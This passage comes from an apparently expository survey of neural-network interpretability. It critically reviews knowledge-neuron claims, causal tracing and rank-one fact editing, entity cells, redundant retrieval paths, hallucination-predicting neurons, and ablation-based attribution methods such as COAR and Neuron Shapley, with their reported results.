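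This means that a small, consistent set of neurons is not in itself evidence of stored knowledge. The neurons found for facts aren't necessarily spurious, since one method could find real structure in both grammar and facts. The plural neuron doesn't quite follow the grammatical rule. Zeroing it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which more often goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

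Zeroing the number neurons also rarely changed which determiner BERT preferred. It still preferred the right one in 94.8% of cases, down from 100%, and that was the largest drop in the four sets of sentences for which Niu and colleagues report it. For facts, they cite a comparison by Yao and colleagues of how often editing knowledge neurons makes a model give the new answer. On the CounterFact set of facts, the rate was 47.86% for T5-XL but only 1.66% for GPT-J. Dai's team had reached 34.4% in BERT, so success depends heavily on the model, and results from BERT may not hold for others.

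### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

An edit can also fail because the editing method is crude. Dai's team added a multiple of the new word's embedding to a neuron's writing vector. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a different way to locate facts and a more careful way to change them.

Their method of locating facts, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct answer is "Seattle":

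1. In the clean run, the researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model loses information about the subject.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one saved activation back at one token and one layer.

If $P_*(o)$ is the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,h}(o)$ is its probability after restoring activation $h$, the effect of $h$ is

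$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{*,h}(o) - P_*(o).$$

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They inferred that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. Dai's procedure would have missed this stage because it scores neurons only at the blank.

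Niu and colleagues, however, found no clear separation between an early stage at the subject and a late stage at the end of the prompt when they traced grammatical agreement. They report the same for many individual facts.

To change a fact, Meng and colleagues treat an MLP layer's output weights $W$ as a memory. The key $k$ is the pattern of activation across all the layer's neurons, and the memory returns the value $Wk$. Rank-one model editing, or ROME, first finds the key $k_*$ for a subject by averaging the activations at the end of its name over a set of texts with random openings. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the weights to

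$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records which neurons tend to be active together.

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves in the same direction, by a fraction of the full change equal to

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

A subject keeps its old output if this ratio is 0 and gets half the change if it is 0.5. The edit therefore affects other subjects to the extent that their activations resemble those of the edited subject.

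Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 CounterFact records, each of which pairs a true answer with a false one to replace it. The table shows how often the false answer became more probable than the true one after the edit, and how often the correct answer remained more probable for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| Edit to GPT-2 XL | New answer ahead on the edited prompt | New answer ahead on paraphrases | Correct answer ahead for similar subjects |
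|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Rank-one editing | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing knowledge neurons barely changed the model's preferences, while rank-one editing changed nearly all of them with little spillover. Rank-one editing also worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing effects were largest on average. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there. Even if they are right, this doesn't support the idea that a handful of neurons holds each fact, because the key used in rank-one editing spans every neuron in a layer.

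### Consequences of an edited fact

Yao and colleagues tested the consequences of an edit as well as paraphrases of the edited fact. For example, after an edit that changes a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should give Boston instead of Dublin as the city where he studied. Editing methods passed about 50% of these tests, compared with 90% of the paraphrase tests.

Niu and colleagues added two criteria. The first, symmetry, applies to relations that pair each subject with exactly one answer. If an edit changes the answer for subject $s$ to $t_*$, the answer to the reverse question about $t_*$ should be $s$. They used rank-one editing to make Rome the capital of Canada in GPT-2 XL. The edited model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

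The second criterion is that an edit should also work when the prompt uses synonyms. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, the model still answered "dentist" when the prompt said "tooth pain" or "odontalgia". Niu and colleagues also built larger test sets in which, for example, the model should call a person "a linguist" after an edit changes that person's field of work to linguistics. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, 96% to 100% of edits succeeded on the original prompt, but the success rates for symmetry and synonyms were much lower.

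The symmetry test is the less damaging of the two. Meng and colleagues had already noted that their edits work in one direction, so changing both takes two edits. A model could store a link from Canada to its capital without storing the link back. The edit also doesn't change Italy's capital, so "Italy" is a reasonable answer to the reverse question.

The edit's failure on synonyms is harder to explain away, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" name the same thing. The formula for the edit suggests that it fails because it is tied to particular wording. It affects a synonym only to the extent that the synonym produces similar activations in the edited layer, and "odontalgia" may produce quite different ones.

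Edits also seem to have too strong an effect. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that when a text mentions the Eiffel Tower, a model edited to place the tower in Rome brings up Rome more readily than the original model brought up Paris.

### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing using averages over many facts, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact. If a model stores one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, the first should be easier to edit in layer 5 and the second in layer 17.

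They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at nine layers and tried an edit at each one. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, the edit's score is

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}.$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.5, because it achieves half of the possible increase.

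At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the editing score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The 0.1 point is less decisive than it seems, because rank-one editing scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last. Nearly all the variance came from the difference between that layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points, although there was much more left to explain. The link was clearest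 in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject. Even there, tracing added only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing finds where the model carries information about a fact during a run, whereas an edit shows where an intervention can change the answer. They therefore don't conclude from the mismatch between the two that causal tracing is wrong. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong edit in one layer might override what several others contribute. Niu and colleagues accept the mismatch but reject Hase and colleagues' broader conclusion that understanding a model's mechanism may not help anyone change its behaviour. They blame the narrow focus on MLP layers, and expect a fuller account that includes attention to give better control.

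If the two methods answer different questions, a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact was stored. Wang and Veitch (2025) make this point more strongly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edit at a given location by adapting techniques for aligning language models. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the whole model. Dai's and Meng's edits are therefore weaker evidence for their claims about storage.

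Localisation methods are better tested on cases where the answer is known in advance. Chang and colleagues built such a benchmark by planting information in chosen weights and checking whether localisation methods could find those weights. In a second benchmark, they removed the neurons a method selected and measured whether the model forgot a memorised text. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the results show that localisation can pinpoint neurons that contribute to memorisation, but that removing them often damages the memory of other texts too. Some methods can therefore find a compact store when there is one. But the planted information was compact by design, so recovering it doesn't show that ordinary training stores facts that way. The damage to other texts also suggests that even verbatim memories share neurons.

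### The same neurons for different facts

If a few neurons store each fact, unrelated facts should mostly have different neurons. They did in BERT, but Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, found the opposite in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small.

Balogh computed Dai's attribution scores for 20 factual prompts and listed the 20 highest-scoring neurons in that layer for each prompt. Eight neurons each appeared on 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, even though the answers included words as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". On average, 7.3 of the 20 neurons on a list belonged to a group of 27 that Balogh had already studied for other reasons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance.

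Setting the 20 neurons for a prompt to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. In Balogh's account, many of these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in". This usually helps, because such words are often correct, and zeroing a group of 20 such neurons made predictions on Wikipedia text slightly worse. But it lowers the probability of a factual answer that attention has already brought into the residual stream. Balogh concludes that the neurons are "routing infrastructure" that adjusts predictions according to context, and that integrated gradients measures their influence on the prediction, not whether they store the fact.

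The rise is strange because the neurons were selected by a score that should be high when a neuron supports the answer. It could occur if the ranking ignored the sign of the scores, or if the neurons affect each other when all 20 are set to zero. Balogh's lists are also longer than Dai's sets of about four, which makes some overlap more likely but probably doesn't explain overlap across 19 of 20 prompts.

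A second experiment measured what the layer's other 3,040 or so neurons contribute on their own. Balogh added up their outputs on 160 factual prompts and ranked every token by the result. The correct answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly those whose wording leaves few possible answers, such as the speed of light in kilometres "per second". It did not reach the top ten for any of the 15 questions about capitals, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd on the one about France.

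These results make it unlikely that GPT-2 small looks up capitals in its last layer. They provide little evidence about earlier layers, and Balogh accepts evidence that MLP layers in the middle of a network promote correct answers. The study covers one small model, with 20 prompts in the main test. Balogh explicitly leaves open whether Dai's neurons store facts in BERT, where information flows differently.

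### Single neurons for people and places

The strongest recent evidence for individual neurons comes from *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026). Yona and colleagues looked for *entity cells*, MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or other named thing whatever the text says about it. They compared prompts about different attributes of the same entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas Dai's team had compared several wordings of the same fact.

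For each neuron they recorded the activation at the last token of the name, and standardised it by subtracting the neuron's average on unrelated prompts and dividing by its standard deviation there. If $z$ is the standardised activation, the neuron's score is

$$S = \frac{\bigl(\text{mean of } z\bigr)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

with both quantities taken over the prompts about the entity. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. If its activation varied more, with a standard deviation of 10, it would score only 10. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole network becomes the entity's candidate cell.

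In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates for 200 popular entities were in the first six of the model's 28 layers, whereas most of the neurons that Dai's method finds in BERT are in the top layers.

To test whether recall depends on these cells, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by a negative number. A factor of −3 on the cell for Barack Obama reduced a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, but left the same measure for Donald Trump at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 showed such an entity-specific effect. This intervention is harsher than ablation because it makes the cell output the opposite of its usual vector, which may itself disrupt later layers.

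The second test was whether a cell could restore recall when the name was missing. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average representation of all the entities. They then set the chosen cell's activation to

$$m + \alpha\,(v - m),$$

where $m$ is its average over entities and $v$ its usual value for the missing one. A question counted as correct if the first token of a right answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

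They ran this test on the 131 entities whose cells had passed the first test. With the real name in place, the model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly by this standard. On those 109 questions, activating the right cell produced correct answers 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for activating another entity's cell and 1.8% for using the average representation alone. Activating a single cell worked for 41 of 79 entities, nearly as many as the 42 for which activating several worked.

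The gap is far too large to be noise, but 63.3% is optimistic because Yona and colleagues chose the best value of $\alpha$ for each entity from nine options between 1 and 200. At the highest values, the cell's activation is far outside its normal range. They acknowledge that a fixed value would be a fairer test.

The method usually found the same cells when the researchers misspelled a name, abbreviated it or wrote it in another script. Yona and colleagues take this as a sign that the cells represent the entity and not its spelling. But several pairs of entities on their list have the same cell, including Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each of these two pairs end in the same word. Because the method reads activations at the last token of a name, some of the cells may respond to a word more than to an entity. Names with the same last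 word don't always have the same cell, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones.

Results in other model families were much weaker.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, cells that passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

This injection test required the correct answer's probability to reach at least 30% of its value with the real name in place and to exceed both controls. Suppressing a cell also impaired recall about the control entity, even in OLMo, where a larger share passed than in Qwen2.5. Yona and colleagues suggest that training data may explain some of the difference between models, but they did not test this.

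### An access point is not a store

Yona and colleagues call an entity cell an "access point" to knowledge, which differs from storing a fact. If the same cell helps the model name both Obama's spouse and his birthplace, its one fixed writing vector can't be the answer to both questions. More plausibly, the vector identifies the entity for later layers, which combine this information with the question to produce the answer.

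Suppressing a neuron that acts as an access point should impair most of what the model can recall about an entity, while suppressing one that stores a single fact should leave the entity's other facts intact. The results for Obama fit an access point. The injection results do too, because one neuron can make an answer available but can't supply it without the rest of the network.

Entity cells are therefore good evidence that a single neuron can have a clear role and a large contribution in at least one model. They don't support the claim that two to five neurons store the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They also show why ablating neurons may not reveal where a fact is stored, even if the model can no longer recall it. The model could need those neurons to retrieve a fact that remains in its weights.

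### Several routes to one fact

If later layers do the retrieval, the next question is which of them a particular fact needs. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They examined whole layers, including both attention heads and MLP neurons, acting on the tokens of the subject's name.

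A correct model completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". The method first finds the earliest layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. It copies the name's representation at one layer into all later layers and checks whether the answer is still "German". On average, this layer was 4.61 in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen.

The method then looks for layers it can skip. It passes the output of an earlier layer directly to a later one and fills the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers were not necessary. The search makes the longest jump that preserves the answer, then repeats from there until it has a path from the name's embedding to a representation sufficient for the answer.

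The average path contained 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. About a third of LLaMA's paths and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. So most facts depend on more than one layer, and those layers need not be adjacent.

Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue into later layers. This produced a different path for the same fact in 80.1% of cases in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. The alternatives were longer and ended much deeper, at layer 13.93 and layer 18.06 on average. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could also join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the correct answer.

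This may explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If a model retrieves a fact by transforming the subject's representation in several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, even one that doesn't add the fact's content. Redundancy also complicates ablation, because the model may still reach the answer by another route, a form of self-repair.

However, a model that can use an alternative path under intervention may not normally use it. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some of these paths could be left over from training. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the gaps with the subject's own earlier representation instead of activations from another prompt, LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, although their length hardly changed. And because each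 step is an entire layer, the results don't rule out that only a few neurons in each layer matter.

The early end of the main paths fits the position of entity cells, but Hochman and colleagues could decode the full name of a multi-token entity from its representation along the path for only 12.9% of the main paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. We would expect a higher rate if models always formed a clear representation of an entity before retrieving facts about it. However, the decoding method may miss representations that later layers can use.

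### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Researchers have looked for neurons linked to errors as well as facts. Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons could predict when it would hallucinate, or confidently state something false. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) asked whether neurons that predict hallucinations in one field of knowledge also do so in another.

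They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six kinds of question: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and faults in code. To measure how much each neuron added to the residual stream, they multiplied its activation by the length of its writing vector. They then trained a classifier to predict from these values when a model would answer wrongly, with a penalty that made the classifier rely on only a few neurons.

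They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifiers averaged 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same field and 0.563 when they came from different fields. Classifiers transferred between law and science better than the average for different fields, scoring 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. Some classifiers did far worse than guessing, and one trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements.

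Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different fields, but their tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. One task is to classify the sentiment of a financial sentence, and another is to make a yes-or-no judgement about code. A classifier may therefore have learned which kind of answer tends to be wrong in a particular test. That could also explain scores below 0.5, if the same kind of answer tends to be right in another test. The name "hallucination neuron" also overstates the finding for neurons that predict mistakes in sentiment classification.

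The neurons did not control the errors either. In three of the models, Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero, and the rate of wrong answers in the same field changed by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the neurons' activations also had no significant effect. Gao and colleagues had reported that scaling such neurons changes a model's behaviour, but they measured how readily the model complied with prompts, not how often it got facts right.

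## Estimating every component's contribution at once

Most ablation experiments remove one component or a group the researcher has chosen. Their results don't show what would happen if some other combination were missing. Even a network with 100 components has about $10^{30}$ combinations, far too many to test. Shah and colleagues' method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates many random sets of components, records the output each time and fits a formula that estimates the output for any other set.

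### From random ablations to scores

Take a trained network with $N$ components and one input $z$, such as a photograph with its correct label. Let $f(z, S)$ be the network's output on $z$ after a researcher ablates the set of components $S$. Shah and colleagues call a simple function that predicts $f(z, S)$ from $S$ a *component model*. A *component attribution* is a linear component model, which adds up the scores $w_i$ of the components still in place:

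$$f(z, S) \approx b + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i.$$

The intercept $b$ is the predicted output when every component is missing. Each set of scores applies to a single input, so the same filter can have a positive score for one photograph and a negative score for another.

For classifiers, the output is usually the *correct-class margin*:

$$f = (\text{logit of the correct class}) - (\text{highest logit of any other class}).$$

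If a photograph shows a ballpoint pen and the network gives "ballpoint pen" a logit of 8.1 and "keyboard" a logit of 9.4, the margin is −1.3. A negative margin means the network's answer is wrong.

COAR has three steps:

1. Choose a fraction $\alpha$ of the components at random, set their weights to zero, run the network on $z$ and record the margin.
2. Repeat this $m$ times with new random sets $S_1, \ldots, S_m$.
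3. Find the intercept and scores that minimise the squared error,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} \Bigl( b + \sum_{i \notin S_k} w_i - f(z, S_k) \Bigr)^2.$$

The third step is ordinary linear regression. COAR needs no gradients, so it works on any model whose parts a researcher can switch off.

### Two components that can replace each other

Suppose a network has two components, A and B, and its output is 5 if either is present and 0 if both are removed. The leave-one-out effect of each is 0, because the other keeps the output at 5. Adding up these effects would wrongly predict that the output stays at 5 when both are removed.

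Regression over all four combinations gives a different answer. The average output is 5 with A in place and 2.5 without it, so A's score is 2.5. B's score is also 2.5, and the intercept is 1.25.

| Components in place | Actual output | Predicted output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 6.25 | +1.25 |
| A only | 5 | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| B only | 5 | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.25 | +1.25 |

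The regression assigns credit to both components, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with the actual outputs. However, every prediction is off by 1.25. The scores also imply that removing A alone lowers the output by 2.5, when it actually has no effect. No other pair of scores could fit all four cases, because in a linear formula removing A has the same effect whether or not B is present.

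The scores also don't show why a component matters. If the output were 5 only when A and B are both present, regression over the four combinations would again give each a score of 2.5, this time with an intercept of −1.25. Duplicates and components that need each other would therefore get the same scores, as they do when integrated gradients scales a whole layer at once. Their leave-one-out effects differ, at 0 for each duplicate and 5 for each component that needs the other, so it is worth calculating both measures.

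An interaction term would separate the two cases. For two components it is

$$f(\text{A and B}) - f(\text{A only}) - f(\text{B only}) + f(\text{neither}),$$

which is −5 for the duplicates and +5 for the partners. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, criticise COAR and similar methods for leaving out such terms. They fitted a nonlinear model instead and read the interactions from its derivatives. But they perturbed the particles in the network's input, not the network's components, and each input had at most 32 particles, which make 496 pairs. The 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50 make about 258 million pairs, so the same approach would be much harder to apply to them.

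### How the ablation fraction affects the scores

The table gives equal weight to the four combinations, as if each component were missing half the time. COAR usually ablates far fewer. Suppose each component is missing 5% of the time, independently of the other. The regression score is then the average output with the component in place minus the average output without it. For the duplicates this is

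$$5 - 0.95 \times 5 = 0.25,$$

and for the partners it is $0.95 \times 5 = 4.75$. These scores are close to the leave-one-out effects, because A and B are hardly ever missing together. If each were missing 75% of the time, the duplicates would score 3.75, so a larger fraction gives more credit to components that can replace each other.

Ablating even a small fraction of a large network removes many components at once. In a ResNet-50, 5% is 1,136 filters, so a filter with many partial substitutes will often have lost some of those substitutes. A COAR score is therefore best understood as a component's average effect in a network that is already missing a given fraction of its components. The score can change with that fraction, so anyone reporting the score should also report the fraction.

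The zero point of the scores is even less certain. COAR leaves the same number of components in place in every run, here 21,584 filters, so adding 0.001 to every score and subtracting 21.584 from the intercept would give exactly the same predictions. The data therefore determine only the differences between scores. Their overall level depends on which of the equally good solutions the regression program returns, so a score slightly above or below zero is weak evidence that a filter helps or harms the prediction.

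### Predicting the effect of new ablations

Shah and colleagues tested COAR on many random sets of components that the regression had not used. For each image, they calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual margins across these sets, then averaged the correlations over images. They did this for three image classifiers, two of them convolutional networks and one a vision transformer (ViT).

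| Network | Training images | Components | Ablated each time | Random ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

On the ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters missing, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins. The best of four alternatives, adding up leave-one-out effects, reached 0.34. The other three were a gradient approximation to leave-one-out and two methods based on integrated gradients. These correlations account for about 42% and 12% of the variance, so COAR is much better but still leaves over half the variance unexplained. Correlation also ignores errors of scale, so predictions that were all twice as far from the average as they should be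 could still have a correlation of 1.

COAR's advantage over leave-one-out doesn't come from using more computation. Measuring every leave-one-out effect in the ResNet-50 takes 22,721 runs per image, including one with the network intact. COAR still did better when Shah and colleagues cut its runs from 100,000 to 20,000. On the ResNet-18, it did better even with a tenth of its usual data.

Predictions become less accurate as the fraction of components removed in the test moves away from the fraction removed for fitting. For the ResNet-18, the correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the filters missing, 0.70 with 12.5% and 0.68 with 15%. On the ResNet-50, scores fitted with 5% missing predicted small ablations better than scores fitted with 10% missing, but large ones worse. Researchers should therefore fit with a fraction close to the size of the ablations they want to study.

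The fraction of components ablated can't be too large, or the network stops working. Ablating 15% greatly reduced the accuracy of the ResNets, but not of the vision transformer. Shah and colleagues also tried a milder intervention on the ResNet-18, halving each chosen filter's activations instead of setting its weights to zero. COAR then had correlations above 0.75 for most fractions between 1% and 40%. The resulting scores also predicted the effects of zero ablation, which is some evidence that they don't depend entirely on the damage caused by setting weights to zero.

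Two further tests used language models. For GPT-2, the components were 64,512 weight vectors, and the output was the average margin over all the tokens of a children's story. The average correlation was 0.85 when 2.5% of the vectors were missing. Phi-2, a larger model, answered yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each component was a block of ten weight vectors, and the correlation was 0.66.

### Attention heads that read images

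In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted COAR to models that answer questions about pictures. They asked ten such models to name the main object in a photograph. They ablated a head by replacing the image's keys and values with averages, which stopped the head from reading the image.

Ablating heads one at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the ten models, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit. Kim and colleagues then repeatedly ablated groups of heads and fitted a linear regression to the results. In every model, the regression explained on average more than 77% of the variance in the logit.

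This figure is higher than COAR's on the ResNet-50, but the task is easier in some ways. The models have far fewer heads than a ResNet-50 has filters, and each ablation blocks only the information from the image.

To check the ranking, Kim and colleagues ablated every head, then restored the highest-scoring ones until the logit had recovered 80% of its range. They also ablated the highest-scoring heads in the intact model until the logit had lost 80% of that range. In both tests, ranking heads by regression score required fewer of them than choosing at random or ranking by attention to the image or single-head ablation. It took many more heads to eliminate the answer than to produce it, and the gap was wider in larger models. Kim and colleagues suggest that these models have redundant heads. A list of heads sufficient for an answer may therefore omit many others that can also produce it.

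*Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) applies the same kind of linear model to image generators. The components are individual parameters, and the output measures how well the generator draws a particular concept.

### Using the scores to edit a network

If the scores predict the effect of ablations, they should help to find ablations with a desired effect. Shah and colleagues calculated scores for a small set of target images $T$, whose classification they wanted to change, and a set of reference images $R$, whose classification they wanted to keep. For each component $i$ they computed

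$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T) - \mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of its scores over a set of images. This is the statistic of an ordinary two-sample t-test. Ablating the components with the highest values should lower the margin on the target images more than on the others, and ablating those with the lowest values should raise it.

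| Aim of the edit | Components ablated | Accuracy on target images | Effect on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 filters of a ResNet-50 | 66% → 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Recognise waterbirds on land | 210 filters of a ResNet-50 | 64% → 83% | Average accuracy preserved |
| Recognise blond men | 26 filters of a ResNet-50 | 47% → 85% | Test accuracy down 5% |
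| Ignore a planted trigger | 25 filters of a ResNet-18 | 37% → 84% | Change of at most 1% |
| Ignore misleading text | 300 weight rows of a CLIP vision transformer | 51% → 89% | Accuracy preserved |

The second and third edits correct shortcuts that the networks had learned from unbalanced data. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and most waterbirds in the training images appear over water. The accuracy in the table is for the worst-performing group, waterbirds on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, hair colour is similarly correlated with gender. The edits needed at most 20 training images from each group, but the researchers also used the worst group's accuracy on a validation set to decide how many filters to ablate, so anyone repeating the method would need group labels for those images too.

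For the trigger experiment, Shah and colleagues added a blue square to half of the aeroplane pictures in the training data. The network then tended to classify anything with a blue square as an aeroplane. Ten pairs of images, with and without the square, were enough to find the 25 filters.

The edit against misleading text had the most demanding test. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can mistake a household object for a taxi if someone attaches the word "taxi" to it. The researchers chose the 300 weight rows using images with text added by computer. Ablating them also raised accuracy from 54% to 86% on photographs with real text. The scores had therefore identified weights that matter for this kind of error in general, not only for the images used to choose them.

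Shah and colleagues also corrected individual mistakes. Ablating three filters changed the ResNet-50's answer for one photograph from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". They found a separate edit for every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, with a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. These edits don't make the network more accurate overall, because choosing each one requires knowing the correct answer and no single edit fixes all the mistakes.

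These edits don't show what role a filter plays. The eight filters ablated to make the network forget fences might respond to wire mesh, diamond shapes or something often seen behind a fence. One of them might work by suppressing a competing class. Shah and colleagues looked at the images on which each of a sample of filters scored highest. For some filters the images had an obvious theme, such as purple flowers or watch faces, but for others they were mixed. A theme can suggest a role, but a high score means only that the margin depends on the filter. Finding out what the filter detects would take stimulus tests like those researchers used for curve detectors.

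The edits are also coarse, since they can only switch components off. Localisation is more likely to succeed for these edits than for edits of facts, because the scores predict the effect of the very intervention the edits make.

### Sharing out performance with Shapley values

COAR had a predecessor that averages over sub-networks of every size. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let $V(K)$ be the network's performance when only the filters in the set $K$ work normally and the others are fixed at their average outputs. The Shapley value of filter $i$ is

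$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{K \not\ni i} \frac{V(K \cup \{i\}) - V(K)}{\binom{N-1}{|K|}}.$$

An equivalent procedure is to switch the filters on one at a time, record how much performance changes when filter $i$ is switched on, and average that change over all possible orders. In the example with duplicates, whichever component is switched on first raises the output from 0 to 5, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a value of 2.5.

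The two values add up to 5, the output of the intact network, as Shapley values always divide the total among the components. They also give equal values to interchangeable filters and zero to a filter that never changes the performance. But they are less suitable than the regression for predicting the effects of ablations. With one duplicate missing, they predict an output of 2.5, while the regression predicts 3.75 and the correct answer is 5.

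An exact calculation would require evaluating the network with every subset of filters, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders of filters instead. To reduce the computation, they skipped the stages at which so few filters were working that performance had collapsed, and they stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. In SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed around 100,000 samples, while their method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The method still takes a lot of computation, because each sample requires evaluating a partly ablated network.

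Ghorbani and Zou measured the performance of Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, by its overall accuracy. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Many of the top 100 were in early layers, whose output the rest of the network depends on. Some may rank highly because removing them disrupts every later layer, rather than because they carry much evidence about the picture.

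They also looked for filters important to one class, after excluding the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top ten filters for "carousel" reduced accuracy on that class to 20%. Removing ten filters chosen by neuron conductance, a method based on integrated gradients, reduced it only to 64%.

Like COAR, the method can help repair a network. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the filters with the most negative values from a network that classifies faces by gender, its accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. Average accuracy on the test set, which was balanced by gender and race, rose from 84.9% to 91.7%.

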